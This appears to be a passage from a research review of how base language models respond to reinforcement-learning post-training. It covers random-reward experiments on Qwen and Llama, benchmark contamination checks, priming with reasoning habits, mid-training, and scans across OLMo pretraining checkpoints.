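That ratio is weaker evidence against the clipping explanation than it seems, because it compares only the sizes of the two parts. Under random rewards, the larger part points in a different direction each time and averages out, while the small correction from clipping is systematic and can add up over hundreds of steps. The unclipped runs that improved are the stronger objection. Shao and colleagues also saw such runs and attributed them to chance, so the dispute depends on how often unclipped runs succeed, and establishing that would take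 many more runs.

In place of clipping, Chen and colleagues propose that the outcome depends on how strong the model already is on the training questions. Suppose that $n_c$ of the $G$ answers in a group are right. With correct rewards, the right answers together receive an advantage of $n_c(1 - n_c/G)$, before the division by the standard deviation. With random rewards they receive zero on average, because some right answers go unrewarded and some wrong ones earn a reward. The expected loss is therefore

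$$\frac{n_c\,(G - n_c)}{G}$$

For a group of 16, the loss is 4 when 8 answers are right, 3 when 12 are right and 1.75 when 14 are right. The variance shrinks in the same proportion. A strong model therefore loses less from the mistaken rewards and trains more smoothly. This matches the reported observation that models starting near 70% had much steadier training curves than models starting near 50%.

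The formula is symmetrical, though, so a weak model with only 2 right answers out of 16 also loses 1.75. To deal with this, Chen and colleagues split the loss into rewarded wrong answers and unrewarded right ones. They show that once a model is right more than half the time, the share due to rewarded wrong answers falls as the model gets stronger. A more basic problem is that random rewards give right answers no advantage on average, however strong the model is. The calculation can therefore explain why random rewards do little harm to a strong model, but not why they improve it.

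Their experiments are more persuasive than the calculation. They trained DeepSeek's distillation of Llama 3.1, and it improved about as much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, although Shao and colleagues had found that Llama's base models get worse. Without clipping, the distilled Llama's accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training became unstable and performance dropped sharply. The smaller and weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not improve as much. They also trained models on harder questions from past AIME exams instead of DeepScaleR. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's performance then fluctuated for 20 passes over the data without meaningful improvement, while the distilled Llama and QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model from Alibaba, improved steadily at first.

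These results show that random rewards can help models outside the Qwen family, and that the same base model can benefit from them on easy questions but not on hard ones. But the distilled Llama differs from its base because of post-training, so comparing them doesn't provide evidence about pretraining. Model strength also doesn't predict all the results in the first experiment. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct started at 36.2% and 36.8% on MATH-500, but random rewards eventually improved the Qwen model, while the Llama models gained little or nothing.

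### The questions used in training

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, trace the disagreement to the prompts. They first used a simple task to see how a model's starting habits limit reinforcement learning. The model earned a reward only if its answer contained a particular film quotation. Qwen2-7B, which began with a probability of about 3.5% of producing the quotation, made no progress for 40 steps and then learned. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B began at about 0.5% and never learned. When the researchers raised the probability beforehand with supervised fine-tuning, models learned quickly, and when they suppressed it, models learned nothing.

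One study trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the base model of Olmo 3 on narrow and broad sets of prompts, giving every answer a random score between 0 and 1. For Qwen, the narrow set was 100 mathematics questions from DeepScaleR, and the broad set was 10,000 prompts from WildChat. For Olmo, the sets were 100 mathematics questions and 10,000 mixed prompts from that model's own reinforcement learning data. The study tracked how predictable each model's output was and how well it scored on a range of reasoning tests. It also applied random rewards to later Olmo checkpoints to test whether further training makes a model more resistant to them.

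They conclude that random rewards on a narrow set of prompts can improve a model in the subject of those prompts, provided it already gives the right answers a high probability. On a broad set, random rewards make the model's output less predictable and damage its abilities. They reason that a model produces its most probable answers most often, so those answers collect the most rewards by chance. If the model is good at mathematics and the prompts are all mathematics questions, these answers are mostly right. The rewards reinforce all kinds of arbitrary behaviour when the prompts are of every kind.

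This explanation of what happens in GRPO is weakened by a point Shao and colleagues had already made, that the most common answers also collect the most penalties. The comparison is also flawed because the broad sets contained 100 times as many prompts as the narrow ones, so the effects of variety and repetition are mixed together. The prompts alone can't explain the original contrast between families, because Shao and colleagues trained Llama and OLMo 2 on the same mathematics questions as Qwen, and those models did not benefit from random rewards. Clay and colleagues' condition that the model must already favour the right answers explains most of that contrast.

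Their finding does help to explain why different groups get different results, since they trained under quite different conditions:

| | Shao and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Clay and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random reward | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | any value from 0 to 1 |
| Training prompts for Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepScaleR | DeepScaleR or past AIME papers | 100 from DeepScaleR or 10,000 from WildChat |
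| Penalty for moving away from the starting model | none | none | part of the stated objective |
| Models other than Qwen2.5-Math | general-purpose Qwen2.5, Llama 3, OLMo 2 | distilled Llama 3.1, QwQ-32B | Olmo 3 |

Chen and colleagues also say that they told the model to put its final answer in a box and that Shao and colleagues did not. Shao and colleagues, however, report using Qwen's default system prompt, which asks for the box. The wording matters because even meaningless placeholder text can raise Qwen2.5-Math-7B's starting score. A fourth group, Oertell and colleagues, found no consistent benefit from random rewards, but according to Chen and colleagues, Oertell's group limited answers to 1,024 tokens, trained on MATH, used a learning rate one-fifth as high and halved the batch size.

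### What the difference between base models establishes

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, treats the mechanism as an open question. Whatever the mechanism, a random reward teaches nothing about which answers are right, so when it reliably improves one base model and not another, the models must have differed beforehand in what they tended to write and how often it was right. All the explanations rely on such a difference, whether in a useful habit of writing code, a high starting accuracy, a high probability on the right answers or a memory of the test problems. Most other recipes don't allow the same conclusion, because a base model may respond well to them by being better at learning from what they teach.

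The comparison between rewards also holds up if the starting scores are wrong, because it depends only on the final scores. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, correct rewards led to a score 7.7 points higher than random ones, while for OLMo 2, correct rewards produced nearly all the improvement. The effect of the reward therefore depends heavily on the base model, and results from testing a new training method on Qwen alone may not carry over to other models. Shao and colleagues tried two published methods that use very little supervision, one that trains on the model's own majority answers to the test questions and one that trains on a single example. Both matched correct rewards on Qwen models but often did nothing on other families. Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model had used a Qwen model. The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends including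 random or otherwise uninformative rewards as a control and testing several model families.

The difference is harder to trace back to pretraining. The two sizes of Qwen2.5-Math were pretrained on the same corpus and both tend to write useful code, and the researchers suspect that the corpus contained many mathematical solutions worked out in code. But a model can also develop such a tendency after pretraining and before reinforcement learning. The OLMo 2 base model never wrote code in its answers to MATH-500, and after supervised fine-tuning it did so in 98.0% of them.

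## Do the gains from random rewards come from memorised test problems?

Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to write code explains only part of its gain from random rewards. Another possible source is contamination, the presence of test problems in a model's training data. Public websites such as GitHub host MATH problems together with their solutions. If Alibaba's pretraining corpus included such pages, random rewards could have raised the score by making the model more likely to reproduce memorised solutions, and the gain alone would not distinguish this from mathematical ability.

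In *Reasoning or Memorization*, a group led from Fudan University tried to distinguish between the two explanations. They reasoned that a model that gains because it is good at mathematics should also gain on unseen problems, while one that gains by recalling answers should not.

### Completing a half-finished question

The group first checked whether the models had seen the test problems by cutting each one off, usually at 60% of its length, and letting the model continue the text. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B was given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It completed the original question word for word (whether 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power) and then worked out the correct answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B continued with a different question, about divisors.

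The main score is the share of problems whose missing part the model reproduces exactly. With the first 60% shown, the results were:

| Test set | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.60% | 21.20% | 3.80% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.17% | 33.73% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.00% | 13.33% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.37% | 0.37% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
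| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last two sets are newer than Qwen2.5, and the zeros there rule out Qwen simply being good at guessing how mathematics questions end. The results depend on how much of each problem the models saw. When they saw 80%, Llama also completed 10% of the AIME 2025 problems correctly. Qwen3, the next generation, shows the same pattern on MATH-500, and its base models complete more problems as they get larger, from 21.8% at 4 billion parameters to 32.0% at 8 billion and 43.6% at 14 billion.

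The group also counted how often the continuation contained the right answer. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 53.6% right and Llama got 2.4%. Llama is a weak comparison, since it got only 1.6% right when it saw the whole question. The AIME 2024 result is more informative, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved four of the 30 problems (13.33%) whether it saw all of each problem or only the first 40%.

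These tests are good evidence that the questions were in the corpus, but weaker evidence that the model had stored the answers. A model that had memorised a question and could solve it unaided would also write out its missing half and then reach the right answer, as Qwen2.5-7B appears to do in the example.

### What the chat template hides

In the same experiments, the chat template was a simpler reason for part of the gain. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 72.2% on bare questions and 50.6% on questions wrapped in Alibaba's chat template. During random-reward training, its score rose from about 50% to near 70%. The Fudan group conclude that most of the apparent gain came from the model getting used to the template and returning to the level it had without one. They take this as a sign of recall.

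But an unfamiliar template could hide skill as well as memory. Averaged over 16 sampled answers per question, the template cut the model's accuracy by 29% on MATH-500 (from 68.5% to 48.8%) and by 39% on LiveMathBench (from 9.5% to 5.75%), where the model had nothing to recall. The LiveMathBench figure is rough because it comes from a low score on 100 problems, but it suggests that the template also suppresses ordinary ability. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta had already trained as an assistant, dropped only from 43.6% to 38.8% on MATH-500 with a single answer per question, so it had much less lost accuracy to recover. That may be one reason random rewards helped it so little.

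### Freshly generated arithmetic

The Fudan group wrote a program that generates random arithmetic expressions, so that no model could have seen the problems before. The expressions take 1 to 20 steps to calculate and use whole numbers up to 100, along with fractions, squares and cubes made from them. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 five-step problems and tested it on 300 others, then did the same with ten-step problems.

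Many of the answers are long decimals, such as 8586.00036544592, so a reward for exact answers would almost never be paid. The group used a graded reward instead. For a model answer $a$ and a correct answer $b$,

$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With the answer above, a response of 8585.5 earns about 0.75 and a response of 8600 about 0.5. The results are therefore average rewards, which measure how close the answers came.

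With correct rewards, Qwen improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. With random rewards, or rewards for matching a wrong answer, it stayed flat or improved slightly and erratically. When the group rewarded every wrong answer and no right one, its performance collapsed. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct also improved only with correct rewards, and it never beat its own best of 16. The Fudan group conclude that random rewards help Qwen on MATH-500 because of contamination, not mathematical strength.

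I don't think the experiment can rule out the model's existing strength as an explanation for the gains. The small gains from uninformative rewards on five-step problems faded on ten-step problems. Contamination can't explain this difference, since both sets were equally new to the model, but difficulty can. The untrained model's accuracy fell as the calculations got longer, so an explanation based on strength also predicts that random rewards will do little on long ones. The experiment also changed both the training and test questions from competition problems to arithmetic.

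A cleaner comparison keeps the training the same and changes only the test. The original random-reward study did this with AIME, and uninformative rewards produced much smaller gains on the 2025 exam than random rewards did on the 2024 exam. That is consistent with contamination, but each exam has only 30 problems, so the 10-point gain on the 2024 exam is about three problems.

### How training might reactivate stored answers

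If Qwen had already memorised the answers, it is unclear why it scored only about 50% before training. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, propose that uninformative rewards switch the model from working problems out to retrieving memorised answers. They examined Qwen2.5-Math-7B before and during training with rewards for wrong answers. For comparison, they used Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, which showed no sign of memorisation in the partial-prompt test.

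Their first measure is perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable. For an answer $Y$ of $T$ tokens to a prompt $X$,

$$\text{PPL}(Y \mid X) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t \mid X, y_{<t})\right)$$

A perplexity of 4 means the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. As Qwen trained on rewards for wrong answers, its perplexity on the correct MATH-500 answers fell, while its perplexity on the full text, including the question, rose. In Llama and OLMo 2, both rose. Yan and colleagues call the Qwen pattern the "Perplexity Paradox" and interpret it as the model building a shortcut from question to stored answer that weakens its general command of language. The fall in answer perplexity is weak evidence by itself, since correct answers become more predictable to any model that gets better at the test.

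They then looked for where in the network the shortcut operates. They labelled a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, and compared these problems with ones whose results did not depend on the training. They copied activations from the trained model into the untrained one, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the accuracy came back. Copying from the feed-forward blocks, which many researchers think store the network's facts, recovered more accuracy than copying from the attention heads. In Qwen, the recovery stayed high up to layer 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. Llama did not show this pattern.

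Yan and colleagues next restored the original weights in the feed-forward blocks of layers 18 to 20 of the trained model. Accuracy on the leaked MATH-500 problems fell from 98% to 86%, while accuracy on the comparison problems barely changed and accuracy on LiveMathBench stayed at 70% on the subset they tested. Resetting layers 21 and 22 instead lowered accuracy on the leaked problems by only 6 points. They conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger the retrieval and that later layers adapt to it.

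The labels are a problem for this reading because they count every improvement on MATH-500 as memory. The model also improved on a few LiveMathBench problems, and they were the same ones under correct, wrong and random rewards. Yan and colleagues tentatively attribute those gains to better formatting. Some of the MATH-500 gains could have the same cause. In the reset experiment, the untrained model already scored 78% on the leaked MATH-500 problems, which is odd for problems selected because it had failed them.

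Yan and colleagues treated MinervaMath as contaminated because uninformative rewards changed its score so much, but in the Fudan group's test Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed only one of the benchmark's 272 problems. Resetting layers 18 to 20 cut accuracy on MinervaMath's leaked problems from 88% to 72%, a larger drop than on MATH-500. If MinervaMath is uncontaminated, as the Fudan test suggests, those layers do more than retrieve memorised test problems.

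In their most convincing experiment, the researchers used a small classifier reading layer 19 to flag questions on which the model seemed to be using the shortcut, and dampened 50 neurons in that layer only on those questions. The classifier flagged 79 of the 128 MATH-500 problems that had gone from wrong to right, and with the neurons dampened the model got 19 of the 128 wrong again. The classifier flagged none of the AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench problems. This ties about 15% of the improved MATH-500 problems to the shortcut. The true share may be higher, since the intervention only weakened the neurons, but the result falls far short of showing that memory accounts for most of the gain.

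### Random rewards on problems without contamination

Two later experiments found gains where contamination is an unlikely cause. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on logic puzzles and tested them on KOR-Bench, a set of reasoning tasks designed not to depend on prior knowledge. Neither model could complete any problem from KOR-Bench's Operation section in the partial-prompt test, yet random rewards raised Qwen's score on that section from 27.2% to 53.6% and Llama's from 60.4% to 69.2%. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, used freshly generated word problems and found that random rewards added 26.8 points on average to an OLMo 2 checkpoint from early in mid-training, but did not reliably improve later checkpoints. Memorised test problems can't explain this gain because the problems were new,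 and Yan and colleagues found no sign of memorisation in this model family.

These gains show that random rewards can help without contamination. They don't rule out contamination in the original result, because a model can memorise MATH-500 and also respond to random rewards for some other reason. Wu and colleagues argue that the better predictor of gains is whether the model already has a fair chance of solving the task, which they measure with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is right. On the sections of KOR-Bench where both models were weak by this measure, random rewards did almost nothing or made them worse. On Operation, correct rewards were still far better than random ones, taking Qwen to 82.4%. Part of the gain also came from formatting, since rewarding only the format of the answer raised Qwen's score by 10 points.

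### Why a table of gains needs a clean test set

A test score can rise after post-training because the recipe brings out a skill, because the model writes in a style that suits the test, or because it memorised the answers. The invented table of base models and recipes doesn't show whether base A gained more than base B from recipe 1 because base A reasons better or because its training data included the test problems.

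The subtraction cancels the starting score, and with it whatever the model could already do before training, but it doesn't remove contamination, because memorised answers that surface only during training are part of the gain. These answers can also distort a comparison between recipes on a single base model. If random and correct rewards both help Qwen2.5-Math-7B retrieve stored MATH-500 answers, both gains include those answers, and the comparison understates how much the model learned from correct rewards.

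Testing on problems the base model could not have seen can rule out memorised answers as the source of the gains, but only if the problems are suitably difficult. Random rewards did not help Qwen on ten-step arithmetic, and we can't tell whether that was because it had not memorised the answers or because the problems were too hard. Ideally, researchers would generate new problems that the base models solve about as often as the old ones, keep the training data fixed, and compare the gains on both sets. Separating skill from habit takes another check, such as scoring each base model with and without the chat template before post-training.

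Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting results on benchmarks published after the model's training data ends, and testing for contamination. A benchmark's date is only a temporary safeguard, since LiveMathBench was new to Qwen2.5 but may be in the training data of a model pretrained next year. A generator can produce a new set of problems for every study.

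## Can an unresponsive base model be made to respond?

Comparing finished base models, as the studies of random rewards do, leaves many possible explanations for why one improves and another doesn't. Changing a model directly is a stronger test. If Llama gains little from reinforcement learning because it lacks some ingredient that Qwen has, adding that ingredient to Llama should close the gap, removing it from Qwen should reduce Qwen's gains, and adding something else should have neither effect. Two 2025 studies ran this kind of test on the same base model, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, with different ingredients.

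### Teaching Llama to check its work

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, trained Llama and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with PPO for 250 steps on the arithmetic game Countdown. In this game, a player combines a few numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32, as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The game needs little mathematical knowledge, and the researchers generated the puzzles at random, so memorised answers are unlikely to matter. Both models started with similarly low accuracy. Around step 30, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate, and it finished at about 60% accuracy, while Llama finished at about 30%.

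The researchers suspected that four habits explained the difference: verification (checking a result), backtracking (abandoning an approach that isn't working), subgoal setting (splitting a problem into steps) and backward chaining (working back from the target). They used GPT-4o-mini to count how often each appeared in the models' answers. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four far more often than Llama 3.2, and more often than even the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Reinforcement learning can't strengthen a habit that a model never shows.

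They then gave Llama the habits through a short round of supervised fine-tuning, which they call priming. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 1,200 puzzles under instructions to use only certain habits, such as backtracking alone or all four together. Llama trained on 1,000 of these solutions for five passes and then went through the same PPO as before. Several control groups trained on other material:

| Llama's training before PPO | Result after PPO |
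|---|---|
| None | about 30% |
| Solutions with the reasoning left empty | 30–35% |
| Solutions with placeholder tokens as reasoning, matched in length | 30–35% |
| Solutions that show the habits | matches or exceeds Qwen |
| Wrong solutions that show the habits | same as with correct solutions |
| Web mathematics rich in the habits | comparable to Qwen |
| Web mathematics with few of the habits | limited improvement |

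The first two controls make it unlikely that Llama only needed to learn the answer format or to write longer responses. The wrong solutions show that it didn't need correct examples of the game either.

The last two rows address the concern that priming on Countdown prepares a model only for Countdown. Qwen2.5-32B sorted mathematical web pages into a set that showed the habits and a set that mostly didn't, then rewrote both as questions with reasoning and answers. Qwen was also instructed to include the habits when rewriting the first set, so the two sets differ in more than the selection of web pages. The comparison still isolates the habits fairly well, because Qwen wrote both sets in the same format and each came to 8.3 million tokens.

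Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the habits are a causal factor in improvement and describe them as necessary. The evidence for necessity is thinner. Testing it would require removing the habits from Qwen and nothing else. In the closest experiment, Qwen trained on the solutions with empty reasoning, then stopped exploring the habits and did worse. But those examples teach a model to answer without reasoning at all, so they remove much more than the four habits.

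### Giving Llama more mathematics

In *OctoThinker*, a group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University put the same Llama model through longer and more expensive training. They first trained it and Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on about 8,000 competition problems. Llama typically boxed an answer immediately, then repeated itself until it hit the 4,096-token limit. The group suspected that a difference in pretraining was responsible, although neither developer has published the details, and tried to compensate with mid-training.

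Extra mathematics alone was not enough. After 20 billion tokens of one collection of mathematical web pages, FineMath-4plus, Llama gained only marginally from reinforcement learning and still fell into repetition. The same amount of text from MegaMath-Web-Pro, which the group consider higher in quality, produced large gains. For the final models, they used 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical web text that a language model had filtered and rewritten, followed by 20 billion tokens in one of three mixtures. The "Long" mixture contained 30% long worked reasoning distilled from stronger models. These are the scores on MATH-500:

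| Base model (3 billion parameters) | Before reinforcement learning | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 7.4 | 10.0 | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.2 after mid-training (Long) | 25.8 | 65.2 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 38.2 | 66.4 | 28.2 |

Mid-training raised Llama's final score by 55.2 points. Of those, 18.4 were already there before reinforcement learning, and the other 36.8 came from a larger gain during it. The treatment therefore changed how the model responded as well as where it started. (The gains mix two kinds of test, since the base models had worked examples in their prompts and the trained models did not.)

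A better starting score doesn't seem to be the whole reason for the larger gain. The two other mixtures, which contained short reasoning or a blend of short and long, gave base models that scored about 31% on MATH-500, five points above Long. After reinforcement learning, Long was slightly ahead of both, especially on harder tests. Similarly, 100 billion tokens of mid-training produced about the same base scores as 70 billion but better results after reinforcement learning. But starting ability matters too, since *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that across checkpoints of a base model, a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally went with a higher pass@k afterwards.

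Two features of the experiment make it hard to attribute the recovery to better reasoning alone. Some of the worked reasoning came from collections built on data sets such as GSM8K and MATH, and the group found that data close to the test problems helped more. The group also changed the recipe during the project. When training became unstable, they replaced the short prompt with a longer one that included an instruction to think before answering, and they kept it for later experiments.

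More recent work suggests that the benefit of mid-training depends on the base model. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), Llama 3 8B generally earned higher rewards in post-training the more reinforcement learning it had during mid-training. Supervised mid-training lowered Qwen3-8B-Base's scores, and adding reinforcement learning left its average accuracy only slightly above its starting value (0.366 against 0.357).

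Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026), in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, tested mid-training on two of NVIDIA's Nemotron models, which already responded well to post-training. The smaller model scored 64.5% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, after 500 billion tokens of mid-training and supervised fine-tuning, compared with 60.7% after the same fine-tuning alone. In a shorter run, mid-training raised the score by 3.8 points when a small share of the data was recordings of AI agents at work, and by 0.8 points without them.

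These differences are between models after post-training, because agent benchmarks give unreliable scores before it. Singhal and colleagues also tried 20 steps of reinforcement learning with one seed, and caution that the results do not show that mid-training increases the gains from reinforcement learning.

### One recipe on ten base models

Both 2025 studies treat Llama as a model that reinforcement learning cannot improve much. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied GRPO directly to ten base models, with no priming or extra mid-training, and all ten improved their average score across six mathematics tests. Each model trained on about 8,000 problems from GSM8K and MATH and received a reward only for correct answers.

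| Base model | Difficulty of training problems | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | hard | 37.2 | 59.5 | 22.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | hard | 27.6 | 49.6 | 22.0 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | easy | 11.3 | 29.2 | 17.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | hard | 18.5 | 36.1 | 17.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | hard | 45.9 | 61.9 | 16.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | hard | 40.3 | 55.2 | 14.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | hard | 43.2 | 56.8 | 13.6 |
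| Mistral 7B | easy | 5.3 | 18.6 | 13.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | easy | 10.6 | 22.0 | 11.4 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | medium | 12.1 | 20.9 | 8.8 |

The gains do not divide neatly by model family. Llama had one of the lowest gains, but the smallest Qwen gained less, and Mistral Small gained almost as much as the specialised Qwen-Math.

The recipe differed slightly between models, as the second column shows. Zeng and colleagues matched the difficulty of the problems to each model's ability, gave the weaker models a simpler prompt, and penalized the two largest models more heavily for moving away from their starting point.

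These adjustments determined whether some models improved at all. On the hard problems, Mistral 7B rarely earned a reward and its training collapsed, while Qwen2.5-7B did worse as the training problems got easier. When the researchers penalised answers that did not put the result in a box, Llama 3.1 8B produced longer and longer text without becoming more accurate. If they had trained every model on hard problems with strict formatting, they would probably have classed Llama and Mistral 7B as unresponsive.

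Llama's improvement also looks smaller if its starting score is measured with a better prompt. Zeng and colleagues tested the base model without worked examples, and it scored 39.7% on GSM8K and 13.6% on MATH-500. *OctoThinker* reports 55.1% and 20.8% for the same model with worked examples. Measured from those scores, the gain shrinks from 39.5 points to 24.1 on GSM8K and from 9.4 to 2.2 on MATH-500. Llama still improved at grade-school problems, but on competition problems, reinforcement learning may mostly have taught it to work without examples.

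The study also weakens the claim that a model must have the four habits before reinforcement learning starts. In Mistral Small, verification and backtracking rose from nearly 0% of answers to about 50% without any priming. A starting rate just above zero may have been enough, because each training step drew eight answers to each of 1,024 questions. A habit that appeared in one answer in a thousand would turn up about eight times per step, and GRPO could reinforce it whenever those answers were right. Mistral 7B improved from 21.2% to 75.0% on GSM8K, yet showed few of the habits on harder problems at any point in training. The habits may matter more in Countdown than in school math, because Countdown is a search game played mostly by trying something and backing out of it. Gandhi and colleagues themselves expect the useful habits to vary with the task.

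Supervised training before reinforcement learning can also lower performance. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral Small on general instructions and then applied the same reinforcement learning. Its best average score was 49.6 with no fine-tuning, 48.2 after 10 fine-tuning steps, 38.9 after 200 and 34.0 after 4,000. Priming therefore works because of what its examples contain, and more conventional examples could have made Llama respond even less to reinforcement learning.

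### Why a repair does not identify the cause

The priming experiment shows that the habits are enough to make Llama respond on Countdown, but it doesn't show that Llama failed because it lacked them. Similarly, *OctoThinker* shows that a large amount of good mathematical text is enough to make Llama respond, but not that a lack of such text caused the failure.

Summaries of this research tend not to separate what was tested from the proposed explanation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) cites *OctoThinker* for the claim that GRPO "failed entirely" on Llama because the model lacked self-correction, not because of its size or architecture. *OctoThinker* varied the text used in mid-training and did not test self-correction separately. Its results do support part of the claim about size and architecture, since mid-training made Llama respond about as well as Qwen without changing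 either.

The wider difficulty is that several different changes can make an unresponsive model respond. Besides habits and mathematical text, researchers have succeeded with easier problems, a simpler prompt and a more generous reward. Clay and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single problem from the 2025 AIME. The model solved it in 3.9% of attempts before training and in 10.2% after training with a reward for the correct answer only. Fine-tuning the model on the solution first raised the final rate to 85.9%. Giving the original model partial credit for five intermediate steps raised it to 92.2%, so the gain from fine-tuning does not establish that the model lacked the relevant knowledge. The experiment covers one problem and a model that Alibaba had already post-trained, and this partial credit requires knowing the solution in advance. It nevertheless shows that changing the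 reward can make a model respond, just as changing the starting model can.

To show that a missing ingredient was the original cause, researchers would also need evidence that Qwen's pretraining supplied it and Llama's did not. The existing evidence is only indirect. Gandhi and colleagues found that backtracking and verification were rare in 200,000 documents from each of two public collections of mathematical text, so Qwen probably did not get these habits from ordinary mathematical web pages. Zeng and colleagues attribute them to the large amount of synthetic data in Qwen2.5's pretraining, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

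### Where the base model ends and the recipe begins

Gandhi and colleagues treat priming as a change to the base model and PPO as the recipe. This report counts supervised fine-tuning, including priming, as part of the recipe, so the experiment compares two recipes, PPO alone and priming followed by PPO. Llama trails Qwen by about 30 points with PPO alone and catches up when priming comes first. The base and the recipe therefore interact, and the claim that "Llama does not respond to reinforcement learning" describes Llama trained with PPO alone.

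The boundary is no clearer for the other repairs. The rewritten web pages count as continued pretraining, but they total only 8.3 million tokens, about one part in 700,000 of Olmo 3's pretraining data, and are already written as questions with worked answers. *OctoThinker*'s 220 billion tokens clearly count as mid-training, but a tenth of the last 20 billion was instruction data, and much of the rest was the kind of reasoning that other projects use for distillation.

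The amount of training needed to make a base model respond is better evidence about its pretraining than the fact that it was called unresponsive. A thousand worked puzzles, many with wrong answers in one version, can hardly have taught Llama arithmetic. It must have learned arithmetic in pretraining but lacked a way of working that used it. Mid-training on 220 billion tokens, however, could have taught Llama much new mathematics, and its score on MATH-500 more than tripled before reinforcement learning began. That experiment therefore can't show whether the original Llama lacked mathematical knowledge, the habit of reasoning at length, or both.

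## When in pretraining does a model begin to respond to post-training?

Llama and Qwen differ in so many ways that even a successful repair leaves the cause of Llama's weak response uncertain. Researchers can make a closer comparison when a developer publishes copies of a model saved throughout pretraining. They can apply one recipe to each of these checkpoints and find when it starts to work. Each checkpoint has its own row in the table of base models and recipes. The rows share an architecture, a tokenizer and the same initial weights, so none of these can explain a difference in response. The checkpoints differ in how much text the model has trained on and, if the developer changed the mix during pretraining, in what kind of text.

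Few developers release such checkpoints, so most of this work uses the Allen Institute's OLMo models.

### Fine-tuning OLMo checkpoint by checkpoint

Sun and Dredze (2024), in *Amuro & Char*, separately fine-tuned evenly spaced checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo. Some runs used 6,000 examples of a single task, such as summarising news articles or judging whether one sentence follows from another, and others used the Tülu instruction data. They tested every checkpoint before and after fine-tuning, with four worked examples in the prompt.

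Sun and Dredze found that continued pretraining improved the model in ways that showed up only after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoints' scores on some tasks rose early and then levelled off, with no improvement after step 342,000. On other tasks, including a yes-or-no reading test, the scores stayed flat throughout. After fine-tuning, the checkpoints differed in other ways. For example, early ones did well only when the test prompt matched the format of the fine-tuning data, while later ones could also handle a plainly worded instruction.

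Fine-tuning on classification tasks also hurt text generation at every stage of pretraining, lowering scores by 61.4% on average compared with the same checkpoints without tuning. Tuning on generation left classification scores almost unchanged, but the untuned checkpoints were already near chance at classification, so their scores could not fall much.

### Three stages in OLMo 2

Mao and colleagues ran a similar scan with reinforcement learning, using the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. They took 25 checkpoints from its main pretraining run, which ended at 3,896 billion tokens, and 12 from the 50 billion tokens of mid-training that followed. They trained each checkpoint for 500 steps with GRPO on arithmetic word problems generated from templates, then tested it on 200 new problems. For each checkpoint, they did four runs that rewarded correct answers and eight in which a fair coin toss decided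 the reward.

| Training so far | Score before (%) | Average gain, correct rewards | Average gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 billion tokens | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 462 billion | 3.5 | 1.8 | −0.5 |
| 839 billion | 3.5 | 27.6 | −0.5 |
| 3,896 billion (end of pretraining) | 2.5 | 79.5 | 4.3 |
| 5 billion into mid-training | 13.5 | 85.9 | 26.8 |
| 13 billion into mid-training | 19.0 | 80.4 | −11.8 |
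| 21 billion into mid-training | 26.0 | 73.5 | 13.3 |

Mao and colleagues divide pretraining into three stages. A *dormant* model improves with neither correct nor random rewards. A *receptive* model improves when the rewards are correct, and an *autodidactic* (self-taught) model can improve even when they are random.

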